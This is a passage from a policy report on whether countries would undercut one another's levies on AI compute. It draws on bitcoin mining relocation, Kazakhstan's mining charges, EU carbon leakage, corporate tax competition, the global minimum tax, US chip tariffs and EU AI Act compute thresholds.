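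The zero for China in August 2021 is almost certainly wrong. Cambridge's researchers infer miners' locations from the internet locations that mining pools (groups of miners who share their winnings) report. China's reported share rose from zero in August to 22% in September, and nobody could have built that many concealed sites in a month. The researchers think many Chinese miners never stopped, but hid their location by routing their traffic through foreign servers. Germany and Ireland together accounted for 5% of reported mining in January 2022, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either country. Some machines that appeared to be in America or Kazakhstan in August may therefore have been in China. The flaw does not affect the world totals, which analysts estimate from the network's own records.

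Even with hidden mining counted, the relocation was large and fast. World capacity in January 2022 was roughly the same as before the ban, while China's share had fallen from 46% to 21%. Mining outside China must therefore have grown by nearly half in nine months. World hashrate would probably have grown without the ban, and some of the new machines abroad would have been there anyway, so leakage was probably lower than the figure of close to 100% that these numbers suggest.

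Bitcoin's design also encourages leakage. The network pays out about the same number of new coins however many machines compete for them, so when Chinese machines shut down, miners elsewhere earned more. The higher earnings attracted new machines until mining was about as profitable as before. AI has no such fixed payout. If a levy closed some data centres, the shortage of compute would raise rents and encourage building elsewhere, but higher prices would also lead some customers to use less.

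Relocation can leave the world worse off if the new host does more harm per machine. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (Sang et al., 2024) estimates that a Chinese ban would cut global emissions by 0.2% if miners spread across other countries in proportion to existing mining, but raise them by 4.4% if miners moved wherever was most profitable.

### Kazakhstan's charge on miners

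Kazakhstan received many of the machines that left China, some of them by truck. Mellerud's *Bitcoin Mining Around the World* puts the country's mining capacity at 500 megawatts in January 2021 and 1,500 that October. Price caps kept electricity at 2 to 3 US cents per kilowatt-hour. The government hoped to collect $1.5 billion in mining taxes over five years, according to Fortune (2021).

Kazakhstan began charging digital miners 1 tenge per kilowatt-hour in January 2022, according to PwC's *A tax on digital mining has been introduced in Kazakhstan*. A month later President Tokayev called that rate negligible, and in July he signed an increase meant to counter electricity shortages, according to CoinDesk's *Kazakh Crypto Mining Tax Hike Signed Into Law by President Tokayev* (2022).

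| In force from | Charge per kilowatt-hour | In US cents |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 1 tenge | About 0.2 |
| January 2023 | 1 to 25 tenge, highest for the cheapest electricity | About 0.2 to 5.2 |
| January 2024 | 2 tenge | About 0.45 |

According to Mellerud, the 2023 charge on electricity from the grid raised the total price to at least 25 tenge, so a miner who paid 5 tenge for power owed another 20. A miner who bought directly from a coal or gas plant owed a flat 10 tenge, which raised the cost of power from about 3 cents to 5.2 cents, an increase of more than 70%.

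By May 2023 Kazakhstan's mining capacity had fallen to 400 megawatts, mostly because of power cuts and government shutdowns rather than the tax. The grid operator began cutting off miners in the south in September 2021, sixteen months before the higher charge took effect. In early 2022 the government shut down or suspended more than 100 mining farms, many of them illegal. According to Bitcoin Magazine, one company abandoned its machines in Kazakhstan in late 2021 because of power rationing, then bought new ones and resumed mining in the United States.

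The expected tax increase may have hastened some departures. Digital Money Box's *Miners Have Moved 30% of Their Equipment Out of Kazakhstan* reports a claim by the country's mining association that legal miners had already moved about 30% of their equipment abroad because of power shortages and the coming tax increase. The association was lobbying against the increase, and its figure doesn't separate the two causes.

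In December 2023 Kazakhstan replaced its range of rates with a flat 2 tenge (State Revenue Committee, 2023). The top rate had lasted a year. Karashev, in *Kazakhstan Association of Blockchain Technologies Outlines Major Changes in Legislation*, credits the change to six months of work with officials and parliament, though he runs the association and has reason to exaggerate its influence. The sequence fits the theory of tax competition, since the government raised its charge, much of the industry left, and the government then cut the charge by up to 92%. But the government could also have cut it because the power shortage had eased, or because a charge that few miners could afford raised little money.

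The tax cut did not bring the miners back. Kazakhstan's share of world hashrate has fallen from 4% before the cut to under 2% now. According to Valiyeva's *Kazakhstan Collected 35 Billion Tenge From Legal Crypto Miners*, licensed miners paid about 35 billion tenge in taxes from 2023 to May 2026, mostly value-added tax on imported machines. That is about $80 million at early-2024 exchange rates, a small fraction of what the government had hoped for. In August 2026 the government offered miners electricity directly from power plants at capped prices, in return for 10% of the coins they mine. It evidently concluded that miners wanted reliable power more than a lower tax.

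### Why AI clusters would move more slowly

Mining machines work independently, so an owner can split them among several sites or run a few in a shed. Estecahandy describes mining in shipping containers, in a former textile factory and in a three-bedroom flat in Almaty. The chips used in an AI training run have to sit together on a very fast network and need far more elaborate cooling than a container provides. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025), as summarised by CoinGeek, says AI operations require "significantly greater capital expenditure" than mining.

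World bitcoin mining capacity took about six months to recover. The Carnegie researchers estimate that a new AI data centre takes roughly two to three and a half years to build. If a levy drove AI compute out of a country, replacement capacity would therefore arrive much more slowly, unless other countries already had suitable empty buildings.

Electricity also matters much less to AI companies than to bitcoin miners. Mellerud thinks Kazakhstan chose 25 tenge, about 5.5 cents, because many miners would barely break even at that price. A miner on Kazakhstan's grid might have owed up to about 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, enough to ruin it. In the Carnegie model, the same charge would add about 11 cents an hour to the cost of running a chip that rents for $10 an hour when new, or about 1% of the operator's revenue.

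Bitcoin mining and AI have begun to share sites. Philpot reports that listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion of contracts for AI and similar computing. These companies own grid connections and can use them for whichever machines earn the most. The shift supports the view that grid connections make AI compute hard to move, but it also gives countries that attracted miners with cheap electricity a head start in attracting AI. These countries will find AI harder to supply than mining when power runs short, because AI data centres usually can't yet switch off instantly, as miners can.

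The relocation that followed China's ban is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast for a compute levy, because the ban made a whole industry illegal and that industry's equipment was unusually portable. Even so, a good part of the industry stayed. Large AI data centres are harder to hide than mining farms, so fewer could stay by evading a levy, but many could stay by paying it.

### Carbon leakage in models and in practice

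Governments that price carbon emissions worry that factories will move to countries that don't. The European Union (EU) has run the best-studied scheme since 2005. Power stations, steelworks and other large emitters must hand in a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and they can trade permits with each other.

Models mostly predict carbon leakage of between 5 and 25%, according to AMO, a Czech foreign-policy institute, whereas studies find that the EU scheme has had very little effect on trade. Under the rule derived earlier for fully global harm, a government facing leakage of 25% would still set its levy at 75% of the harm its own residents suffer. If compute leaked no more than carbon does in these models, countries would lose much more from ignoring harm to foreigners than from undercutting each other.

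*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, a systematic review, compares predictions with studies of schemes in operation. Predicted leakage rates are lower when a scheme covers more of the world's emissions or includes measures against leakage, and when the model covers the whole economy instead of one industry. Studies of actual schemes find leakage in some places. American states that price carbon import more electricity from states that don't, and some companies covered by the EU scheme and by China's pilot schemes have invested elsewhere. The findings on trade in goods are mixed.

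Those two kinds of leakage are the closest to what might happen with compute. Electricity crosses state lines instantly, much as computing jobs move between existing data centres. A company that builds its next factory abroad resembles an AI company choosing its next site. Cement and steel are a poorer guide because they are heavy, so shipping costs give local producers a protection from untaxed competitors that AI services lack.

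### Why free permits complicate the comparison

The EU gave many industries most of their permits free. Suppose a steelworks emits 1 million tonnes a year and a permit for one tonne costs €20. The company pays €20 million if it has to buy every permit, and €2 million if it gets 90% of them free. Either way, it gains €2 million by cutting its emissions by a tenth, because it can buy fewer permits or sell spare ones, so it has the same incentive to reduce pollution.

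But a company with free permits has less incentive to leave. A company that buys all its permits saves €20 million by moving abroad, while one with free permits saves only €2 million, because it stops receiving them when it closes the plant. The free permits are partly a payment for staying, so finding little leakage under these conditions does not show that companies would stay if they had to buy all their permits.

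According to AMO, the widely accepted explanation for the lack of leakage is that free permits were generous and carbon prices were low to moderate. Low prices also make any leakage hard to detect among other changes in an economy, as an older UK government study points out. Some companies adapted without leaving. The Brussels think tank Bruegel cites research by Colmer and colleagues, which found that French manufacturers cut emissions substantially without becoming less competitive.

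The EU may also have paid companies that would have stayed anyway. Industries that the European Commission considers at risk of moving abroad receive a larger share of free permits, according to its *Carbon leakage*. Carbon Market Watch's *The Phantom Leakage* estimates that companies made up to €50 billion from the carbon market between 2008 and 2019. The group campaigns against free permits and its figure is a maximum, but governments offering tax breaks for data centres have the same difficulty telling which companies would really leave.

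The EU may soon provide a clearer test of how companies respond to a carbon price. Between 2026 and 2034, it is phasing out free permits for industries covered by its new carbon border charge, according to Frontier Economics (2026). Companies in those industries will then pay closer to the full price of their emissions. But the border charge will also protect them in their home market, so researchers will still not observe how companies respond to a carbon price with no protection at all.

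Compute levies can be softened in the same way. Alberta lets operators credit its levy against corporate tax, so if few data centres leave, that will be weak evidence of how they would respond to an ordinary levy, just as Europe's early experience is weak evidence of the effects of a full carbon price.

### Four decades of falling corporate tax rates

The average headline rate of corporate tax in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from nearly 50% in the early 1980s to below 35% by 2001 and about 24% by the mid-2020s. People who predict a race to the bottom usually have this decline in mind.

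Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano (2008), in *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?*, tested whether governments set corporate tax rates in response to one another. They used data from 21 OECD countries between 1982 and 1999 to estimate how each country's rate depended on a weighted average of the others'. When the others cut their headline rates by one percentage point, a country cut its own by roughly 0.7 points.

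A response of that size makes a large difference when all countries come under pressure at once. Suppose the end of capital controls leads every government to cut its rate by one point. Each then responds to the others' cuts with a further cut of 0.7 points, then 0.49, and so on. The cuts add up to about 3.3 points, so more than two thirds of the total fall comes from governments reacting to one another. Because each round is smaller than the last, rates settle at a new level instead of falling to zero. With the 0.5-point response in the earlier two-country example, the total would be 2 points.

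The estimate is less certain than it looks, because governments facing the same pressures can make similar tax changes without reacting to one another. Chirinko and Wilson found an apparent race to the bottom among American states, but once they accounted for shared pressures, states tended to move their taxes in the opposite direction from other states. Devereux and Loretz judge the overall evidence on tax competition to be inconclusive at best, with the clearest signs of it inside the European Union.

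Countries react more strongly when their economies are open, which suggests that competition for investment played some part. If voters were only comparing their politicians with those in neighbouring countries, openness to capital would not matter. However, Devereux and Loretz warn that openness is hard to measure. A country may allow capital to leave freely, but the cost of moving a factory may still keep the factory there.

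### Why revenue did not fall with the rates

A cut in the corporate tax rate from 50% to 35% leaves revenue unchanged if taxable profits rise by 43%. Something like this happened in many countries. Devereux and Loretz cite a European committee, chaired by Onno Ruding, which found in 1992 that average corporate tax revenue had risen during the 1980s while headline rates fell.

Governments had restricted deductions, which made more of each company's profit taxable. Profits probably also grew because companies moved production to cheaper places or closer to their customers and suppliers. A government could therefore lower its tax rate and still collect as much money, although it might have collected more at the old rate.

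The combination of lower rates and fewer deductions also shifted tax from very profitable projects to barely profitable ones. Suppose two projects each cost 100, and one brings in 110 and the other 200. At a 50% rate with all costs deductible, they pay 5 and 50 in tax. At 35% with only 90 of the cost deductible, they pay 7 and 38.5. Devereux and Loretz suggest that governments may have intended this shift, because multinational companies tend to be both more profitable and more mobile. Today's AI data centres would pay less tax under such a reform.

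Compute levies should be compared by what companies actually pay, because published rates can be a poor guide to revenue. Corporate tax revenue held up even though rates fell a long way, and a compute levy could keep its published rate while exemptions and credits cut its revenue to almost nothing.

### Moving profits and moving machines

Companies can reduce their corporate tax without moving staff or equipment. Suppose an AI company earns $100 million a year in profit in a country that taxes profits at 30%. It transfers the rights to its model to a subsidiary in a country with a 5% rate, and the subsidiary charges it $100 million a year to use the model. Their combined tax bill falls from $30 million to $5 million.

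Devereux and Loretz separate three decisions that respond to different measures of tax. Where a company reports its profit depends mostly on the headline rate. Where it puts a whole project depends on the average tax on the project over its life, after deductions. How much it expands depends on the tax on the last, barely profitable part of the investment. Governments can therefore compete fiercely over headline rates without much investment moving. The 2008 study found stronger evidence of competition over headline rates and the average tax on a project than over the tax on its last part.

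This distinction explains why tiny tax havens trouble much larger countries. Companies can report a great deal of profit in a haven that has no room for a substantial share of the world's factories. A levy on chips or electricity is much less exposed to havens, since a small island can register a thousand AI companies but can't supply ten gigawatts of power. The serious competitors are countries with large grids, which are far fewer.

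A levy on data-centre revenue lies between a tax on profit and a tax on chips. A company that rents computing to its own subsidiary can set a low price and report little revenue where the servers are. The Senate staff's plan to estimate receipts from costs would limit this, as would an approach based on electricity. The more a compute levy depends on a company's own accounts, the better a guide corporate tax is to what will happen to it. Governments have since agreed a global minimum tax on profits, partly because companies were using internal prices to shift profits to low-tax countries.

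### How fast, how far and where it stops

Undercutting can happen only as fast as companies can threaten to leave and governments can respond. Bitcoin miners needed about six months to rebuild elsewhere, and Kazakhstan took less than a year to abandon its highest charge. Headline corporate tax rates took four decades to halve. Undercutting on AI compute should be slower than in mining but faster than in corporate tax, because companies can't quickly move a finished data centre but are always choosing sites for new ones. Governments might respond before any compute has left. Finland offered its refund within months of deciding on the tax rise, when Google had only paused.

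How far rates fall is harder to generalise from one activity to another. Kazakhstan cut its top rate by 92%, but it had set that rate high enough to drive miners out. Corporate tax rates halved from a level that governments had sustained for years. Neither case implies that a compute levy would collapse if it started at a few per cent of revenue while data centres were very profitable. A levy set high enough to slow AI down would be more like Kazakhstan's.

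Rates did not fall to zero in any of the three cases, but not all of the reasons apply to compute. Corporate tax stops people from avoiding personal income tax by earning their income through a company. That reason could not protect a compute levy, so the survival of corporate tax at about 24% is weak evidence of how low a compute levy would go. Voters also want business to pay what they see as its fair share. This could protect a compute levy, and the recent American elections suggest that it might.

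Electricity charges give more direct evidence. Hebous (2023), in *Cryptocarbon*, estimates that a charge of 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour would cover the climate damage from mining, or 8.7 cents with air pollution included. Kazakhstan, which gets about two thirds of its electricity from coal, now charges miners a tenth of the lower figure. Data centres pay about 0.6 cents in Norway, 1.1 in Virginia and 2.24 euro cents in Finland, all below the 3.2 US cents that Hebous and Vernon-Lin propose for them. Competition is only one possible reason for these low rates, since none of the three governments set out to charge for climate damage. Charges of a cent or two have lasted where power is scarce, but no government has yet shown that a much higher charge would last.

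## Ways to limit undercutting

A government that wants to charge data centres more than a cent or two per kilowatt-hour risks being undercut by governments that would charge less. It can agree a minimum rate with them, tax the AI services they export, or tax AI customers in its own territory instead of its data centres. It can also support a charge on chips before they reach any data centre, or rely on a government with authority over the competing governments or over the companies.

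### A minimum rate with top-ups

The most developed shared minimum is the 15% global minimum tax on the profits of large multinationals, which governments agreed in outline through the OECD in October 2021. No country has to raise its own rate, because others can collect the difference. Suppose a company earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. It pays $5 million there and owes a $10 million top-up. The host country can collect the top-up if it has passed a law to do so. If it hasn't, the parent company's home country can collect it, and if that country doesn't, other countries where the company operates can share it. The company pays $15 million in every case, so a host that doesn't collect the top-up gives up $10 million without becoming more attractive.

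Most of the companies that own AI compute no longer face the full rule. In January 2026 the 147 members of the OECD-led group behind the tax agreed to exempt eligible multinationals from top-ups to their home country or to third countries. According to RSM, only the United States met the conditions at that point. Mayer Brown (2026) explains the justification that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits robustly enough. The exemption covers financial years from 2026 onwards, once each country has adopted it. Grant Thornton notes that American companies still owe tax under the full rules for 2024 and 2025. Host countries can also still charge them their own top-ups.

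If a country grants an American company such as Google or Amazon a tax holiday on its data-centre profits, only that country can therefore collect the minimum tax's top-up on those profits. If India charged the top-up, its 20-year holiday would lose much of its value. The United States also taxes its companies' foreign profits, but it pools profits from different countries, so high taxes paid in Germany can reduce the US tax due on profits covered by the holiday in India.

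Companies from other countries can also keep part of the benefit of a tax holiday, because the top-up calculation excludes some profit in proportion to a company's payroll, buildings and equipment. For buildings and equipment, the exclusion started at 8% of their value and is due to fall to 5% by 2033. For a data centre with $1.8 billion of equipment, $300 million of yearly profit and no local tax, a 5% exclusion would remove $90 million of profit from the calculation and reduce the top-up from $45 million to $31.5 million. The January agreement added separate relief for tax incentives that depend on real local activity, which could reduce the top-up further, according to Mondaq. Governments could redesign their data-centre incentives to qualify for it.

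A minimum tax on profit also does not limit exemptions from sales tax or electricity tax, which were the main incentives in the American states and the Nordic countries. Bloomberg Law's *Data Center Tax Breaks' Public Impact Depends on Their Design* (2026), an opinion article by an industry director, notes that Singapore offers efficient data centres ten-year corporate tax holidays. It urges governments to review such incentives in light of the minimum tax. A government that did so might switch to tax breaks that the minimum does not cover.

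Countries could instead set a minimum rate for the compute levy itself. The European Union has a minimum electricity tax, but it is so low that it hardly restrained Sweden and Finland when they cut their rates for data centres. EU tax laws need the consent of every member, so the countries that want the lowest rates can keep the minimum low.

A modest minimum levy can benefit even the country that undercuts. In the earlier example of a large country and a small one, competition led to levies of 75 and 50, and the small country collected 2,000. Suppose a treaty sets a minimum of 60. The small country charges 60, and the large one can then raise its levy to 80. The small country hosts 36 units instead of 40 but collects 2,160, while the large country's revenue rises from 4,500 to 5,120. At a common rate of 80, the small country would collect only 1,600. Governments should therefore find it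 easier to agree on a minimum slightly above the lowest existing rate than on one rate for everybody. The small country could still gain 45 by secretly cutting its levy to 52.5, so somebody would have to check what operators actually pay.

### Charging imports at the border

The EU's carbon border charge, which took full effect in January 2026, applies to imported steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy certificates for the emissions released in making these goods, and the certificate price follows that of EU permits. They can subtract any carbon price already paid abroad. Suppose making a tonne of steel releases 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the EU price is €80 a tonne and the exporting country charges €30. Once the EU has phased out free permits, the importer will owe €100. The exporting country could collect that €100 instead by raising its own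 price to €80, and its steelmakers would be no worse off on sales to the EU. The charge gives other governments a reason to tax carbon even without an international agreement.

A similar charge on AI would apply to services from countries with a low compute levy or none. Suppose France taxes compute at 10% of its cost, and a French company buys $1 million of AI services that used $400,000 of compute in a country with no levy. The border charge would be $40,000. To calculate it, the French tax office would need to know how much compute the service used, where it ran, and what levy the operator had paid there.

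This information is harder to obtain for AI than for steel. A steelworks stays in one place and releases a fairly predictable amount of carbon per tonne, while an AI operator can move requests between countries within minutes, and two answers of the same length can take very different amounts of compute. Providers that let customers keep processing inside one region must have some record of where requests run, but a foreign tax office would need a way to verify it. Where carbon data is missing, the EU applies default values, often set high enough to encourage companies to report the real ones. France could likewise set default compute values for each type of model.

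Training compute is even harder to include in a charge on imports. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on compute to train a model that later earns $10 billion worldwide, including $200 million from France. France accounts for 2% of sales, so it could attribute 2% of the training compute, or $20 million, to its imports and charge a 10% levy of $2 million. But nobody knows a model's total sales until the developer retires it, so France would have to estimate them. A model that a French company downloads for free also has no import price.

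A border charge also protects operators only in their home market. French data centres would compete on equal terms for French customers, but unlike untaxed rivals, they would still pay the levy when serving customers in Brazil. France could refund the levy on exports, but the levy would then no longer discourage compute used for foreign customers. This limitation matters more for AI than for cement, because one data centre can serve much of the world.

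### Taxing where people use AI

In March 2026, Irwin and colleagues argued for token taxes largely because they would be charged where the customer is billed. Countries with no AI companies or large data centres could therefore collect them too.

Sellers might under-report tokens, so Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies check the reports against their own records. If those checks fail, the government would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, much as Norway has used standard prices to tax oil. As a last resort, auditors would examine the model's internal workings. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two methods still have unsolved technical problems. Much of this may be unnecessary for a tax set as a percentage of the bill, since the tax office can start from invoices, as it does for value-added tax. Token counts would matter more when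 a company sells AI as part of something else, such as a phone subscription.

Irwin and colleagues concede that calculations may be easier to audit than tokens. They prefer to tax tokens because a count of calculations gives little information about what the model is being used for, and because more efficient software would reduce a calculation tax on the same work. They argue that a token tax would stay constant in that case, which is true of a fixed charge per token. But they propose a percentage of the price, so if competition forced the seller to cut prices as its costs fell, the tax would fall too. A government that wants to restrain compute, rather than tax the value of AI, would also have good reason to tax calculations. Irwin and colleagues are open to combining the two taxes.

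They would exempt businesses' purchases of AI, for the reasons Korinek and Lockwood give. This is hard to reconcile with the aim of making up for lost taxes on labour. A bank that replaced its call-centre staff with AI would pay no token tax, and the government would have to rely on other taxes on the bank or its customers. But exempting businesses reduces one risk of relocation, because companies that use a lot of AI would not need to move abroad to avoid the tax.

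*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, published in June 2026, estimates what a tax on local use could raise in an economy that imports its AI. In its simulated mature economy, a 10% levy on AI revenue recognised in Britain raises about 3.7% of national output. It raises the same share whether all the AI servers are in Britain or only 20% of them, because the tax is defined by where revenue is recognised. The 3.7% figure assumes that AI revenue is about 37% of output, far more than it is today.

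The simulation also shows that a foreign owner can try to avoid the levy by booking the income from British customers through a subsidiary in a low-tax country, although moving servers to Oregon would not reduce its British tax. With a full package of taxes in force, this avoidance lowers Britain's revenue from about 7.6% of output to 5.3%. A levy on what British customers pay should be harder to avoid than one on the revenue a company chooses to report in Britain, though a seller could still disguise part of the price as a payment for something other than AI.

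No tax on use can fully reach training, because a training run has no customers. If a company trains a model in Norway and sells it in Greece, Greece taxes the sales and Norway collects nothing. Greece's tax affects the training only indirectly, by making the finished model less profitable. It has no effect on a model the developer keeps for its own research, gives away, or sells only in countries without the tax. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to find companies that avoid the tax by running freely available models on their own chips, but this would bring the government back to tracking hardware.

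### Charging for chips at the source

A few companies design almost all advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them. A charge at the design or manufacturing stage would apply wherever the chips are eventually used. If a data centre's chips cost $1 billion, a 10% charge adds $100 million whether the data centre is in Virginia, Finland or the Emirates, so no host country can attract it by offering a lower rate. A handful of governments could impose the charge, instead of the dozens that might host compute.

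The closest existing example is the US charge on certain AI chips sold to China. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD said they would pay the government 15% of their revenue from some sales there. President Trump later approved sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 in return for a 25% share. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips* reports doubts about whether the deals were legal.

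In January 2026 the US government turned the charge into a 25% *import* tariff, using a law that allows tariffs for national security, according to *Trump enacts 25% tariff on chips* (Buchwald and Eadicicco, 2026). Chips made in Taiwan enter the United States for testing by an outside laboratory, incur the tariff, and then continue to China.

The tariff was still 25% in November, but Nvidia had just stopped the sales it applied to (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Nvidia had begun shipping H200s to China by August and had sold $2.4 billion of chips there under licence in its latest quarter (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). If the tariff applied to the full amount, it raised about $600 million that quarter. Nvidia expects no data-centre revenue from China in the current quarter.

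This episode shows that a government can collect a heavy charge from one or two suppliers with little need to inspect data centres. But the tariff exempts chips that stay in American data centres, so it makes compute more expensive in China and gives companies a reason to keep their chips in the United States. A charge meant to stop countries undercutting one another would have to apply to American buyers too.

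Buyers can also refuse to pay. Jacobs reports in *The US formalizes 25% tariff on Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips* that Chinese customs officials delayed or blocked some H200 shipments early in 2026, and that Beijing has encouraged companies to use Chinese processors. A charge on American designs gives Chinese chipmakers a price advantage, and a higher charge increases the incentive to build a rival supply. If factories in another country became able to make comparable chips, the governments of supplier countries could start to undercut one another just as host governments do.

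A charge on new chips also collects nothing from chips already in use. The money goes to the government that controls the supply, while the strain on the grid and any job losses may occur in other countries. Host countries might support such a charge if the suppliers' governments shared the revenue, but the United States has kept all of it.

### Action by a higher government

A higher level of government can cancel the benefit of undercutting. Senator Bernie Moreno's bill would do this to American states by charging a data centre a federal tax equal to any tax break or other financial incentive it receives from a state or local government. If Ohio exempted a company from $10 million of sales tax, the company would owe $10 million in federal tax. Ohio would lose the revenue and the company would gain nothing, so Ohio would have little reason to offer the exemption. The state has committed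 at least $2.3 billion to such exemptions, according to WOWO's *Ohio Sen. Bernie Moreno Calls for End to Data Center Tax Subsidies*, and Google, Meta and Amazon each have agreements worth roughly $600 million over 40 years.

The federal government would first have to decide what counts as an incentive. Americans for Tax Reform, a group that opposes tax increases, asks how the government would value each state's tax breaks and what would happen if the state disagreed. Some states exempt business equipment in general. If the federal tax cancelled those exemptions for data centres, they would pay a tax that other businesses do not. If it did not, a state could protect its data centres by exempting every company's equipment. States with no sales tax would have no exemption to cancel, so they would become more attractive to data centres. Any state could also compete by issuing permits faster.

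EU rules already limit the state aid that members can give companies, and the European Commission can order a government to recover aid that breaks them. In 2024 the EU's highest court upheld an order for Ireland to collect €13 billion from Apple. The rules also contributed to Norway's reluctance to set special electricity tax rates. But they only restrict favours to particular companies or industries, so a country can still charge every business a low rate.

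Neither Congress nor the Commission can stop a country outside its territory from offering a lower rate. Moreno's tax could even make moving abroad more attractive. In the Carnegie model, losing state incentives costs an American data centre $338 million, or about 3% of its value, and a company could avoid that loss by building in another country.

### Taxing companies wherever they build

A company's home government could remove the advantage of building where levies are lower by taxing the company's data centres abroad. On 20 November 2026 President Trump said that American technology companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built AI data centres in other countries. He gave no details of the plan and had not yet told his officials about it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says he plans to penalise US tech companies*. He said he would not allow Google's projects in Finland,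 and argued that China would otherwise take the data centres. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) notes that Congress holds the power to tax and that Trump did not say what authority he would use.

If the United States charged its companies 3% of their data-centre revenue worldwide, minus any similar levy they paid to a host country, an American company would not lower its tax bill by moving data centres from Virginia to Finland. Finland could charge up to 3% without adding to the company's total bill, so it would have a strong reason to do so. This would work like the top-up in the global minimum tax, but only one government would have to agree to it. Such a tax could matter a great deal because five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI compute.

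Trump threatened to tax only data centres abroad. Such a tax would protect an American levy from foreign competition, but it would also draw compute away from countries that charge the same rate or more. It would be more a trade barrier than a defence against low taxes, and other governments could retaliate.

Leasing could weaken either version. Trump did not say whether the tax would apply to data centres that American companies rent, according to the Australian Computer Society. Companies that rent out space own 87% of Australia's data-centre capacity, so a tax on buildings would miss most of the compute that American companies place there. A tax on chips would still reach any machines they own, and to avoid it they would have to rent chips from a foreign owner. An effective tax would therefore have to cover what American companies rent as well as what they own.

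Companies also have reasons to build abroad that a tax would not remove. Some countries require companies to store data locally, and users far from a data centre experience delays. A high tax on foreign data centres could therefore lead American companies to serve customers abroad badly, or leave them to foreign rivals. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, also argued that keeping all of America's infrastructure in one country would leave it vulnerable.

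### What a country gains by staying out

The earlier ten-country example shows why voluntary agreements are fragile. With no agreement, each country collects about 444. If all ten charge 80, each collects 1,600. If one stays out, its best levy is about 51, which attracts 46 units of compute and raises about 2,350. The other nine collect about 1,370 each. That is still far more than with no agreement, but each would collect more as the one outside.

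Top-ups can remove the gain from staying out. Suppose the data centre owners' home countries raise the total charge to 80 wherever a data centre is located. The outsider then attracts no extra compute by charging less. With a levy of 51, it hosts its usual 20 units and collects about 1,020, while other governments collect the remaining 580. It could collect the whole 1,600 by charging 80 itself. But if the owners come from a country that does not charge top-ups, the outsider gains as much from staying out as before.

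| Device | Who has to act | What others can gain by not taking part |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum rate with top-ups | The main operators' home countries | More compute, if those home countries charge no top-up |
| Border charge | One large market | Untaxed sales outside that market |
| Use-based levy | Any country with customers | Cheaper AI for local users, but few extra data centres |
| Charge on chips at the source | A few supplier countries | More customers for rival chipmakers, but nothing for hosts |
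| Home-country levy | Mainly the United States | An advantage for companies based elsewhere |

A use-based levy is the only one of these that a small country could adopt alone with much confidence, provided it taxes sales by local and foreign companies alike. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* cites the commentator Dave Friedman's objection that a tax on American providers would in effect subsidise foreign ones. This is a serious problem for a levy on providers because they are American, but it does not apply to a levy on everything American customers buy, whoever sells it.

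A small country's greater worry is retaliation. Several European countries have taxed the local revenue of large internet companies, most of them American, and the United States threatened tariffs against countries that would not withdraw the taxes. Irwin and colleagues therefore recommend that a group of countries, such as the EU, adopt a token tax together, so that the United States would find it harder to punish. Even a few large markets might be enough. The group's purpose would not be to stop members undercutting one another, since a use-based levy gives data centres little reason to move.

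Such a group would still need another way to tax training. The two measures that cover training without tracking each model's sales are a charge on chips at the source and a home-country levy, and both depend heavily on the United States. The January 2026 agreement on the minimum tax lets American companies avoid all top-up taxes except those charged by host countries. The American chip tariff exempts data centres in the United States, and President Trump threatened to tax only data centres built elsewhere. The agreement, the tariff and the threat all favour American companies or sites, and none would help other countries keep their own levies.

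## What undercutting would mean for governing AI through compute

Some supporters of a compute levy care less about revenue than about overseeing the companies that train the most powerful models. Compute governance means tracking compute, limiting it or attaching conditions to its use. Countries could weaken such governance by undercutting one another's levies.

### Why regulators count compute

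Sastry and colleagues consider compute a good target for regulation partly because large data centres are hard to hide, chips can be counted and withheld, and a few firms dominate chip design, chip manufacture and the lithography machines that print the circuits.

A developer also has to plan its compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. A threshold based on compute can therefore give a regulator early warning.

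The EU's AI Act relies on two such thresholds. The law firm Steptoe says the EU's AI Office treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can produce language, or images or video from text. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is capable enough to pose systemic risks. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that second threshold, or before training if it can foresee crossing it. The developer can contest the classification with evidence that the model is less capable than the law presumes.

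The earlier hypothetical data centre, with 10,000 chips averaging 400 trillion calculations a second, would pass 10²³ calculations in about seven hours and 10²⁵ in 29 days. At $2 an hour per chip, the longer run would cost about $14 million. The largest data centre listed in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. At the same speed per chip, it would pass 10²⁵ in under five hours.

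Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) reports that the office can now demand documents, evaluate models, fine developers and order models off the market. An amendment in July postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

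A fixed threshold becomes cheaper to reach every year. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If that continues and chip rental prices fall accordingly, the $14 million run will cost under $3 million in four years, and better software will make the resulting model more capable. Sastry and colleagues also warn of narrow models that need little compute but have dangerous abilities. A compute threshold is therefore mainly a way to choose which developers to examine closely. The European Commission can add models to the systemic-risk group on other grounds, such as tests of their capabilities or their number of users.

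A levy could support this kind of oversight by making large training runs more expensive, producing records of who holds compute, or paying for regulators. Undercutting would weaken the effect on price the most.

### How long a levy would delay training

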